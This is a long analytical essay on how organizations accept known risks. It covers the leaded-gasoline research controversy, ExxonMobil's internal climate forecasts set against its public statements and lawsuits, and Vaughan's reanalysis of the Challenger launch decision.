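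The companies did act on the danger to their workers. DuPont moved to an enclosed process, and after March 1925 no more manufacturing workers died until the late 1950s. Oil company employees further down the supply chain fared worse. An internal history by Ethyl Corporation (1966), which a staff member wrote in 1947 and executives later circulated, records more than a hundred poisonings among them, many linked to cleaning storage tanks. More than twenty died before Ethyl overcame its reluctance to intervene in its customers' operations.

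### The danger in the street

Exhaust was a different problem, because fuel companies diluted the additive roughly a thousandfold and any harm would develop slowly. GM paid the U.S. Bureau of Mines to study it. Rosner and Markowitz traced how the terms became more restrictive. In 1923 the bureau agreed to issue no press reports during the study, and its staff avoided the word "lead" in their own letters in case newspapers obtained them. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later Ethyl asked for the right to approve them, and the bureau gave in.

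The bureau published its preliminary findings on October 31, 1924, the day after the last Bayway death. It had exposed animals to exhaust and judged the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and kept lead dust from accumulating. Clark had expected the dust to accumulate on busy roads. Henderson predicted in an April 1925 speech, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed.

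The Surgeon General called a conference for May 20, 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading American authority on lead, argued that employers could control conditions inside a factory, but nobody could control them across the whole country. Most of the public health experts present still thought it unfair to ban the additive without proof of harm. The conference asked for an expert committee, which had about seven months to report.

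The committee studied 252 men in Ohio, comparing 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline with 57 who did not, and with 61 men from factories with heavy lead dust. Some of the men exposed to leaded gasoline had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", and sales resumed that year. Its members also warned that longer exposure might cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and they urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research.

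### Kehoe's argument

Kehoe was a young physiologist at the University of Cincinnati when GM hired him in 1924 to find out what was making its workers ill. At the conference he promised that if anyone could show "an actual danger to the public", the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline at once. Until then, he said, they should not discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces the industry's defence over the next forty years to this promise.

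Kehoe's rule, though it sounds fair, allowed sales to continue until critics proved harm, even if lead in exhaust was doing slow damage in the meantime. The medical director of a New York hospital that had treated Bayway workers proposed the opposite rule, under which the companies would withhold the product until someone showed conclusively that it was not poisonous. That rule has a weakness too, because, as an industry writer pointed out in 1975, nobody can ever be certain that a substance has no ill effects. A regulator has to settle for some amount of evidence in between, and Kehoe's rule required a great deal of evidence from critics and almost none from the companies.

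He supported the rule with a theory of how the body handles lead:

1. People have always taken in lead with their food and water, so some lead in the body is natural.
2. The body can cope with it. Kehoe gave volunteers measured amounts to eat or breathe, in some cases for years, and concluded that they usually came to excrete as much as they took in.
3. Lead does no harm below a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.
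4. The public is far below the threshold, so its exposure is of little concern.

The second step is weaker than it looks because a body that excretes as much lead as it takes in can still hold a harmful amount, just as a bath with the tap running and the drain open can stay full. The third step depends on what counts as harm. Kehoe looked for symptoms that a doctor could detect in an examination, so a child who had lost a few points of IQ but otherwise seemed well would have counted as unharmed.

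The choice of comparison groups protected the first step. With Graham Edgar, who directed GM's technical research on the additive, Kehoe compared mechanics, drivers and filling station attendants who worked with leaded gasoline to men who did not. But the men in the second group also took in lead, from food, water and other industrial sources. Suppose a person in an unpolluted world would carry 1 unit of lead, an ordinary city worker carries 100, and a mechanic who handles leaded gasoline carries 120. Kehoe's comparison would find a modest excess of 20% and treat the city worker as normal. It could show whether the mechanic's job added much lead, but not whether the city worker's level was safe.

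The method also became less informative as Ethyl sold more of its product. By the late 1930s nearly 90% of American gasoline contained lead, so even clerks who didn't handle fuel were breathing leaded exhaust. If the additive was harming the whole population, a study of this kind would compare harmed people with slightly more harmed people and find little difference. The government committee's use of lead-factory workers for comparison also made harm harder to detect, because almost any garage worker would look healthy beside men who breathed lead dust all day.

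### Forty years with one main laboratory

Nobody carried out the committee's plan for continued public research. Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for further studies under the Public Health Service's supervision, and the service agreed. He later directed the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which Ethyl and other companies built and largely supported. He was also Ethyl's medical director and a consultant to DuPont.

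The internal history describes the arrangement with pride. Its writer recalls that the "initial deadly threat to the survival of the industry" had brought the manufacture, sale and blending of the additive under one professional influence, and that nobody else had the information needed to give sound advice. The writer also says the research programme was justified partly as a defence against lawsuits. Ethyl therefore had a legal interest in what its medical director found, although that does not make the results false.

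Kehoe told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that makers and distributors of the additive had sponsored the bulk of the research on lead in the general population. A government health official called it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the work on a medical question. Outsiders occasionally studied lead. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it, and the work did not continue.

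### Patterson and Needleman

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to date the Earth by measuring the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays in meteorites. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair. While developing strict methods to keep it out, he found that earlier researchers had mistaken modern, contaminated levels for natural ones. In 1965, according to Caltech, he published an estimate that Americans carried as much as 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors, and wrote that the average resident was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

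City air in the 1960s contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, far below the roughly 100 micrograms that Kehoe estimated to be safe. But it was about 2,000 times the natural level, which Patterson put at 0.0005 micrograms. He and others later found that recent layers of Arctic ice and ocean sediment held far more lead than layers from before the industrial revolution. These findings refuted the first step in Kehoe's argument, but they did not show that anyone was ill. Patterson argued that lead below the threshold probably had effects that doctors could not detect, but he had no direct evidence of them.

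Blood tests had been the usual measure of lead, but Herbert Needleman and his colleagues found that teeth were a better record of past exposure. They collected teeth from about 2,500 primary school children and compared the lead in them with the children's school performance, allowing for social background and other influences. They reported in 1979 that the more lead children had in their teeth, the worse they performed on every measure. PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead* notes that the damage could be lasting even in children with no outward signs of poisoning, whom Kehoe's definition of poisoning would have missed.

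A study like this cannot exclude every other cause, and researchers working with the lead industry emphasized this limitation. In 1982 one of them accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and the accusation was investigated. A second investigation, in 1991, began with a suggestion from a law firm that represented Ethyl. Both investigations cleared him, and researchers in other countries obtained results similar to his.

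By then the government had begun removing lead from gasoline, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the health rule of 1973, credit independent scientists with a critical role in it (*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, 2009). Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule and held that regulators did not have to prove actual harm first, the reverse of Kehoe's position in 1925. At about that time the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. That was about a fifth of Kehoe's threshold, but well above the limit of 10 micrograms that health authorities adopted for children in the early 1990s. By 1996 the average had dropped to 3.6.

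### Deceit or sincere error

Historians who read this record as suppression rely on the claims that the companies knew leaded gasoline would harm the public and that they hid safer alternatives. The journalist Jamie Kitman made both claims forcefully in The Nation in 2000, and Kovarik has argued for them at length. Rosner and Markowitz focused on the companies' control over the government's research. Kovarik criticizes them for assuming that the additive had made the modern car possible.

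The most damaging evidence in the Midgley papers concerns alternatives to tetraethyl lead. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on gasoline with 30% alcohol, and praised the fuel's "tremendous advantages". In March 1923 he privately advised Navy fliers to use a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol instead of his own product. Yet in April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" for preventing knock. He may have meant the only additive that worked in tiny amounts, since alcohol and benzene had to be a sizeable share of the fuel, but a reporter was unlikely to know that. Kettering was more careful at the May conference. He acknowledged that alcohols and similar compounds prevented knock, but said they were unsuitable for the great volume of ordinary gasoline.

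Alcohol faced real obstacles. Prohibition made it hard to obtain even for tests, and DuPont estimated in a 1919 study that replacing gasoline entirely with alcohol would take more than half of the country's grain and sugar. A 20% or 30% blend would have needed much less. After Bayway, Kettering also tried a German iron additive that he called "non-poisonous" in a draft telegram, but he was unhappy with how it ran in a test engine. The companies looked for substitutes, but they misled the public about what they had found.

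The evidence that they knew exhaust would harm people is weaker. In December 1922 Midgley told a chemist at Cornell that some of his men might get painter's colic, a symptom of lead poisoning, and that this was "nothing to worry about as several of our boys have it". This was a private business letter, so he had no obvious reason to pretend. He seems to have thought the illness harmless because it was common, which is close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance. In 1960 Standard's Frank Howard recalled Midgley explaining early on that everyone was always exposed to lead, and said this had seemed to settle the matter. Howard was defending his own past, but his account fits Midgley's letters.

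Kehoe's reaction to Patterson also suggests sincerity. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but still recommended publishing it, so that others could face and demolish the argument. Someone who secretly knew that Patterson was right would more likely have advised rejecting it. Kehoe's idea of poisoning was also fairly conventional in the 1920s. *Round and Round It Goes* describes most of the early literature on children and lead as reports of acute hospital cases.

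Some of the industry's advisers had doubts they did not share with the public. Frederick Flinn, who did a study for Ethyl, wrote to a government official that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" and asked him to keep the remark confidential. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, privately agreed with a colleague who thought that lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that such standards would hold back progress. He also wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that reported "complete safety". These letters are good evidence that the experts exaggerated their confidence in public, but they do not show that Ethyl's directors had the same doubts.

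Most of the papers that could show whether Ethyl deliberately accepted the risk are missing. Kovarik found no public copies of Midgley's laboratory notebooks, the early reports on workers' health or the minutes of Ethyl's board. The documents released in 1991 end in the late 1920s, so they cannot show what Kehoe or his employers believed in 1950.

### How a company can stay uncertain

On the present evidence, Sloan and his colleagues knowingly accepted the danger to plant workers, and Midgley misled the public about alternatives. Most likely, senior people were sincerely uncertain about the danger from exhaust and had arranged matters so that little would resolve their uncertainty.

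Before GM hired Kehoe, it had asked Henderson to study the additive. Henderson refused because the terms would have left him too little freedom for a question of such public importance. Kehoe, who was thirty and had no comparable reputation, accepted the work. GM did not have to ask him for a particular conclusion, because it could employ someone who found its terms acceptable and its product plausible, and keep paying him while his results were reassuring. Even if Kehoe was honest, that is little evidence that the people who chose him acted in good faith.

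Ethyl's directors would probably not have met the legal test for wilful blindness, because they could have pointed to decades of research they had paid for. In laboratory experiments, some people choose not to learn whether their decisions hurt others, but an Ethyl manager in 1950 could have read every study his company had sponsored and still come away reassured. His situation would have been close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, though earlier executives had helped to create it.

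The industry still made deliberate choices, but they were about who would investigate the danger. Ethyl demanded the right to approve the Bureau of Mines' reports in 1924, and after 1926 the industry took on research that government experts had wanted Congress to fund. An assessment of a similar company should therefore examine its research contracts and what happened to scientists who refused its money, as well as any memo admitting the danger.

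## ExxonMobil: accurate forecasts and public doubt

Far more evidence survives of what ExxonMobil's staff believed about global warming than of what Ethyl's directors believed about exhaust. From 1977, ExxonMobil's scientists recorded how much warming they expected, and enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with measured temperatures. The comparison is strong evidence that the company understood the hazard, but much weaker evidence that anyone there chose to accept it.

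### The documents

In 2015, Inside Climate News and the Los Angeles Times published internal papers from Exxon, which had merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. The papers showed that company scientists had been warning executives about "potentially catastrophic" warming since at least 1977. ExxonMobil called the allegations false and "deliberately cherry-picked", and told people to read the documents themselves. Two Harvard historians of science, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, did so, as they recount in *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, an op-ed on Harvard University's website.

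Exxon's documents included memos and briefings for managers, scientific papers published by its staff, and "advertorials", paid newspaper columns in the style of editorials. Only the memos had been private. The company's scientists published a good deal of their research, often with academic co-authors. This is an important difference from the cigarette makers, who kept their most damaging research to themselves.

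The memos reached senior people. In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, showed the corporation's Management Committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In 1982 Exxon's research and engineering company prepared a briefing on the greenhouse effect that was marked proprietary and circulated widely among managers.

### Scoring the forecasts

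Historians had quoted these papers at length, but nobody had systematically checked their numbers until Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for forecasts of temperature over time that came with an assumption about future carbon dioxide or other influences on the climate. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five scientific papers from 1985 to 2003 contained such forecasts. Some had separate forecasts for high, central and low emissions, which made 16 projections in all. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these projections and taken the other four from outside researchers.

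For each projection, the researchers fitted a straight line to the forecast temperatures from the year of publication to 2019, or to the end of the forecast if that came sooner. They fitted another line to the observed temperatures. They counted the projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero. Ten of the 16 projections met this test. Of the other six, two forecast too much warming and four too little.

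A forecaster can also get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much fuel people will burn, which is not a mistake about the climate. So the researchers ran a second test, which divides the warming by the change in radiative forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases in watts per square metre. Where a document did not give the forcing, they calculated it from the carbon dioxide concentration at the start (C₀) and later (C):

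ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

implied warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square meter. Suppose a scientist expects the concentration to rise from 340 to 410 parts per million (ppm) and the temperature to rise by 0.6°C. The forcing from that increase is about 1.0 watt per square meter, so the forecast implies about 2.2°C of warming per doubling (0.6 × 3.7 / 1.0). If people then burn less fuel than expected, the temperature forecast will be too high, but the 2.2°C may still be right. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test.

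Supran and colleagues report that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. The lower figure is the ten out of 16 that passed the first test. The higher figure, ten out of 12, comes from the same test but counts each graph or table once, however many emissions scenarios it contains. Both figures are weakened because a forecast with wide error bars passes more easily than a precise one. The two graphs or tables that failed were among only three without error bars.

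The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's typical error with the error from assuming that the temperature would not change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than "no change" scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, so their errors were typically about a third as large as the error from assuming no warming. Projections from the company's own models averaged 72%. The earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated warming so much that it scored minus 22%, while the central forecast in a 1985 paper scored 99%. The 1982 briefing's main forecast scored 82%, although it narrowly failed the accuracy test.

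The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C per decade, and their average skill score was 69%. Two of those 18 were also among the company's 16, but leaving them out made almost no difference. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

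### What a good forecast can prove

These results suggest that Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists did, but they do not show that it knew more. Eleven of the company's 12 in-house projections came from work with academic co-authors, so they were unlikely to differ much from academic projections. A government official who read the journals in 1985 could have learned nearly everything that Exxon's managers knew about the expected warming.

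The scores also depend on hindsight. A manager reading the 1982 briefing could not know that the forecast would prove accurate, so his state of mind has to be judged by how confident his scientists seemed at the time. Supran and colleagues put the uncertainty in the company's projections at 21% either way, close to the 16% for independent scientists and far too small to include the possibility of no warming. But this figure is the margin of error on the average of all 16 projections, and a manager who had only one or two of them would have faced more uncertainty. Company scientists never suggested in any of the documents that human-caused warming would not occur, which is better evidence of their confidence.

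The company's scientists also predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their estimates, in ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, had a median of 2000, with a margin of five years. This is partly in the company's favour, because an executive who said in 1988 that nobody had yet detected human-caused warming would have been consistent with their forecast. By 2004, the median date had passed, and international scientific assessments had reported a human influence since 1995. ExxonMobil still said publicly that uncertainty limited any objective measurement of the human role.

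Since the Management Committee saw Black's graph, it is hard to believe that top executives were unaware of the problem. But skill scores can't show whether the executives who approved an oil field or an advertisement in, say, 1990 had the forecasts in mind. Establishing that would require minutes, budgets and testimony.

### Private papers and public columns

In an earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared what the company wrote for different readers. They used content analysis, classifying the position each document took so that they could count positions instead of choosing quotations. Their 187 documents included internal papers, scientific publications and advertorials in the New York Times. The internal papers and peer-reviewed studies overwhelmingly accepted that climate change was real and human-caused, while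 most of the public communications promoted doubt. Supran and Oreskes also looked for discussion of stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that companies could not profitably sell if governments restricted emissions, and found it in 24 documents but in none of the advertorials. They credited the company with advancing climate science but concluded that it had misled the public.

The later work on forecasts makes it possible to set some public statements beside the company's own numbers:

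| Subject | Company scientists | Company leaders and publications |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more carbon dioxide | A 1982 projection implies 1.3°C more warming at 600 ppm than at 450 ppm | Rex Tillerson, chief executive, 2015: "We do not really know" the effects of 600 versus 450 ppm |
| Quality of climate models | The Exxon scientist leading the work in 1985 called it "state of the art" | Lee Raymond, chief executive, 1999: "completely unproven climate models" |
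| Global cooling | Black's 1977 briefing predicted an unusually hot period | Raymond, 1997: "prophets of doom" had predicted a new ice age in the 1970s |
| Human contribution | Median estimate from 1979 to 1985: detectable in about 2000 | Company website, 2007: "very difficult to determine objectively" |

Tillerson's statement is the easiest to compare with a number. A difference of 1.3°C between 450 and 600 ppm equals roughly 3°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, the central estimate in recent international assessments. He could fairly have called the figure uncertain, but his company had published or privately circulated estimates of it for more than thirty years.

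An internal Exxon memo from 1988 set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, which suggests that the company emphasized doubt intentionally. This resembles the tobacco industry's strategy of creating doubt, but there was more real uncertainty about the climate in 1988 than about cigarettes. A company can stress uncertainty that its staff sincerely believe exists. The strategy became harder to defend as the evidence accumulated and the public message stayed much the same.

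ExxonMobil objected to how the 2017 study selected documents and to its combining of two companies' records. Both objections have some force. Journalists and campaigners tend to publish alarming memos, and if the released papers are more alarming than the rest, the contrast with the advertorials will look too large. Combining the records matters because much of the early private record is Exxon's, while many of the early public statements were Mobil's. If, for example, an Exxon scientist had forecast warming in 1985 and Mobil had paid for a sceptical column in 1995, two competing companies would have taken different positions. Showing that Mobil had lied would require evidence of what Mobil's own people knew.

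Supran and Oreskes defended their work in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), and the 2023 study answers much of the criticism. It covers every publicly available internal document on human-caused warming that its authors knew of, including those ExxonMobil had released itself, and they took nearly all the scientific papers from the company's own lists. This rebuts the charge that they picked convenient examples, although they could not correct for other people's choices about which memos to release.

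In the dispute over whether to treat Exxon and Mobil separately, the most useful evidence comes from statements for which only one company was responsible. The 1988 memo and Raymond's 1997 remark both came from Exxon, although Supran and colleagues mistakenly describe Raymond as the head of Mobil that year. After 1999 there was a single company, whose scientists published forecasts of warming in 2003 while its press releases and website questioned the human role. The case for deception is therefore stronger for the years after the merger than for those before.

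Supran and Oreskes have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their oil shares. However, the forecasts and temperature records are public, so anyone who distrusts the authors can repeat the calculation.

### The trial that ExxonMobil won

ExxonMobil's record has been through one full trial, in New York in 2019, and the company won. The state's attorney general had spent three and a half years on investigation and discovery, during which the company handed over millions of pages. Eighteen witnesses testified over twelve days. In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, Judge Ostrager (2019) found that the state had not proved its case even on the ordinary civil standard.

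The attorney general alleged that between 2013 and 2016 ExxonMobil told investors it was allowing for the cost of future climate regulation, but privately used lower costs to assess its investments. PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks* summarizes the accusation as keeping two sets of books.

ExxonMobil did have two measures of carbon costs. One was a "proxy cost" of carbon, which represented all the policies governments might adopt to discourage oil and gas use. In the most developed countries, it approached $60 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2030 and $80 in 2040. Planners used it to forecast demand and, from that, the price of oil. The other was a "greenhouse gas cost", the amount a particular project might have to pay for its own emissions. It was generally lower, and local planners could replace the company's default figure with a better one.

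The difference could be large. A hypothetical Canadian oil project that emits a million tons a year would face costs of $80 million annually at $80 per ton, but only $3 million if the provincial government charged $30 per ton on a tenth of its emissions. For some projects in Alberta, ExxonMobil's planners based their costs on existing local law, which taxed only a percentage of emissions. The attorney general argued that they were wrong to assume those costs would not rise. The company replied that its oil price estimate already included the proxy cost, and that planners should use the most accurate local figure they had.

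Ostrager accepted this explanation. He found that the company had presented the two costs as separate measures and had never led the public to believe that they had the same values. In one of two reports to shareholders in March 2014, the company said its businesses had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when they sought money for projects. But the attorney general's reading was not unreasonable, because the other report described the $80 proxy and then called it "this GHG cost", the name of the supposedly separate measure.

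The state also had to show that any misleading statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The judge thought no reasonable investor would act on speculative costs twenty or thirty years ahead for projects the company had not identified. He saw no evidence that the reports had moved the share price or that analysts had paid attention to them. The state's first witness, an investor who had pressed ExxonMobil for more disclosure, testified that the company had published the reports in good faith.

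The verdict did not settle what ExxonMobil knew about warming, because the state did not have to prove it. The disputed statements concerned the cost of government policy, and a company can predict a carbon tax without believing the science behind it. The two statutes did not require proof of intent either. The judge said that two other fraud claims, which the attorney general had withdrawn before closing arguments ended, would also have failed, but those concerned the same accounting. He wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that nothing in his opinion absolved the company of responsibility for its emissions.

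One ExxonMobil department prepared the proxy cost for the annual energy forecast, and another prepared the project costs. Outsiders reading a company's files may find different numbers in two documents and suspect that one is meant only for the public, when the cause is an ordinary division of labour. In 2014 ExxonMobil partly aligned the two measures for 2030 onward. The attorney general treated this as a sign that the earlier reports had been misleading, but witnesses testified that it reflected an expectation of carbon taxes. Staff had been considering the change for at least four years before the reports appeared.

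### The pending lawsuits

Dozens of American cities, counties and states are suing oil companies over climate change, and some cases have reached discovery. In *State of Vermont v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al* (2026), a Vermont Superior Court judge recorded that the parties were exchanging evidence on the state's claim that oil and gas companies hid what they knew from consumers. Massachusetts has questioned ExxonMobil staff under oath in a similar case, and a court there ordered the company to hand over disputed documents involving the consulting firm McKinsey, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Massachusetts Court Said Exxon Must Produce Contested McKinsey Documents*. In Washington State, a judge has scheduled trial for February 2028 in two Native American tribes' suits against ExxonMobil, Chevron and others, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash.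 Tribes' Climate Suits*. The companies had asked for October 2029.

The Supreme Court may stop many of these cases. On October 5, 2026, it heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, filed in 2018 against ExxonMobil and Suncor, another oil company. Boulder wants compensation for local damage from climate change, including worse wildfires, and alleges that the companies played down a danger that their own research had identified. The companies argue that the Constitution and the federal Clean Air Act bar state courts from awarding damages for greenhouse gas emissions. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the case was about deception, not emissions.

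A majority of the justices seemed sceptical of Boulder's suit, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly cited earlier rulings that treat pollution across state lines as a federal matter. But several justices also resisted the companies' broad constitutional argument. Justice Elena Kagan asked why the suits over tobacco and opioids could go ahead if this one could not. The companies' lawyer replied that those cases involved more specific harm and no air or water pollution.

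The justices may not reach that question. Boulder's case has had no trial or final judgment, and *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that both liberal and conservative justices asked whether they could hear it so early. The case will continue in Colorado if they decide they cannot, or if they tie, which is possible because Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, leaving eight justices. A decision is likely by June 2027. If the companies win, suits for damages like Boulder's will probably end before most of them produce any documents. Consumer protection cases such as those in Massachusetts and Vermont have a better chance of surviving because they concern what companies told customers, but a broad ruling could endanger them too.

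### Separate proof of knowledge, deception and choice

In April 2026 the Massachusetts attorney general's office made some of its evidence public by filing previously undisclosed papers about the company's internal deliberations. Kusnetz (2026) reported on them in October in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*. Regunberg (2026), an advocate for holding oil companies liable, describes several of them in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* and presents the papers as proof of decades of deceit. The papers are more informative if one asks separately what each could prove.

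A 1992 paper on the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada, is evidence of what the company knew. It predicted that warming would thin the ice and concluded that offshore work would become "easier and less costly". People who apply a forecast to their own business probably take it seriously, so the paper is evidence of belief in the forecast, which skill scores cannot provide. But it does not show that anyone approved a project because of it, or that the people who wrote it had any part in the company's public statements.

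The testimony of Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's former algae fuel programme, is evidence of deception. In a 2018 press release, the company presented algae fuel as a climate solution that it would soon produce on a large scale. Asked under oath whether a statement in the release was misleading, Weissman said that all its clauses were "patently false" and added, "And I told them so." If the people he told approved the release after hearing his objection, this would be close to direct proof that they knowingly misled the public. A court would need to know who they were and when he told them. Even a proven lie would not establish what executives believed about the effects of oil, because the statement was about a supposed remedy.

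Neither document shows a decision to accept the danger of warming. Exxon kept selling oil after 1977, but so did competitors with no comparable research, and governments that could read the same science kept encouraging people to buy it. A candid company might have sold just as much. Perhaps executives weighed the expected damage against the profits and chose the profits. Or perhaps nobody asked them to make that choice, because the company's business was producing oil and each new field needed only the usual approval. The second possibility is close to structural drift, and it could be true even if the public affairs department deliberately deceived people. To prove deliberate risk acceptance, a plaintiff would need something like an investment paper in which managers discussed producing less oil because of the forecast warming and decided against it.

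## The Challenger launch: documents that overturned a finding of misconduct

ExxonMobil's executives may never have discussed whether to accept the danger their scientists forecast, but people at NASA discussed a specific danger hours before they accepted it. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning because of the cold. Their managers overruled them, and NASA went ahead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. Diane Vaughan at first thought the launch was the plain case of deliberate risk acceptance it appeared to be, but she changed her mind after reading the files.

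The engineers worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between booster segments. Cold makes rubber stiff, and a stiff ring may not seal a joint in time. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that the engineers advised against launching below 53°F and that it was 36°F at liftoff.

A presidential commission learned that O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. It described an agency that was short of money and desperate to stay on schedule, and whose managers had apparently broken NASA's rules by not telling their superiors about the engineers' objections. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, said that officials were playing "Russian roulette", launching again because they had got away with it the last time. On this account, the managers were amoral calculators who weighed the crew's safety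 against the schedule.

### Vaughan's evidence

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she changed her mind about the Challenger launch. She had wanted an example of misconduct by an organization not run for profit. She expected to write one chapter about it, but ended up publishing a 500-page book ten years after the accident.

The commission had asked NASA for every document on the boosters. Vaughan's descriptions of the archive vary, from over 122,000 pages to more than 200,000 documents. It also includes about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the people they interviewed never testified in public. Vaughan questioned many participants herself, but she waited until 1992 to question the five key NASA managers, when she knew enough to ask them things the commission had not.

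In earlier research she had sorted statements by topic. Doing that here would have separated each remark from what the speaker knew when making it, so she reconstructed the decisions about the boosters in date order. For each decision, she compared what people later told investigators with the papers they had produced at the time. The commission had only three months, and its members searched the documents by keyword. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on January 27, and the commission called the seven who had opposed the launch to testify but none who had supported it.

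In the thirteenth month she checked three of the most controversial rule violations against NASA's written procedures. In all three, managers had followed the rules. Other evidence also changed once she read it in context:

| Evidence | How it looked after the accident | What Vaughan found |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable risk" on booster charts | Managers were gambling | The phrase was on charts for other shuttle parts too. A 1981 procedure required engineers to judge whether the risks that remained were acceptable |
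| Waivers of a 1985 "launch constraint" on the boosters | The project manager ignored an order not to fly | A constraint triggered an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception after that review |
| A 1977 memo by Leon Ray of NASA | Ray called the design unacceptable | Ray wrote that "no change" to the design was unacceptable, listed possible fixes, and later joined the team that made them |
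| A 1985 memo by Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol | Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" and managers ignored him | "Catastrophe" was an official category for the effects of a failure, which NASA applied to more than 700 parts |

The first and third of these corrections are hard to dispute. The waivers are more awkward for NASA than Vaughan's account suggests. Managers imposed the constraint after extensive O-ring damage, then waived it before every remaining flight that year without fixing the problem. They obeyed the rule, but a review that ends in a waiver every time offers little protection. Her reading of Boisjoly's memo is the weakest, because an engineer can use an official word and also mean it. However, she reports that before the night of January 27 both he and Ray had agreed the boosters were an acceptable risk.

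### One cycle of normalization

Vaughan found that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters repeatedly went through the same five steps. A launch in January 1985 is a good example because it involved cold weather. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the loss of a second shuttle with the Challenger accident, gives the details.

1. **Damage appears.** The shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three nights of unprecedented cold. Afterwards, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring and reached the secondary ring behind it. The joint had nearly failed.
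2. **Engineers treat it as a greater risk.** They saw a strong warning and realized that they needed data on cold and erosion.
3. **They analyse it.** The erosion of the primary ring was within the range of earlier flights. The secondary ring, which they regarded as a backup, was undamaged. Such cold was unlikely to return to Florida.
4. **They redefine it as acceptable.** The tests on cold became a low priority.
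5. **The shuttle flies again and comes back.**

After the fifth step, the damage became part of a new baseline. The original design allowed for no erosion, but engineers could now compare the next damaged ring with one that had survived. The Columbia board likened this experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. When the cold returned a year later, the engineers still had no test data on its effects to support their objection.

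Feynman criticized the third step. NASA credited the O-rings with a safety margin of three because the erosion had gone only about a third of the way to failure. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, quotes Feynman's reply that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety margin, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

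The fifth step was also less reassuring than it seemed. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, and Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. If Feynman was right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 launches before *Challenger*'s last would succeed. Those 24 successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate as under Feynman's, which is very weak evidence that the shuttle was a thousand times safer than he estimated.

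### Why nobody stopped it

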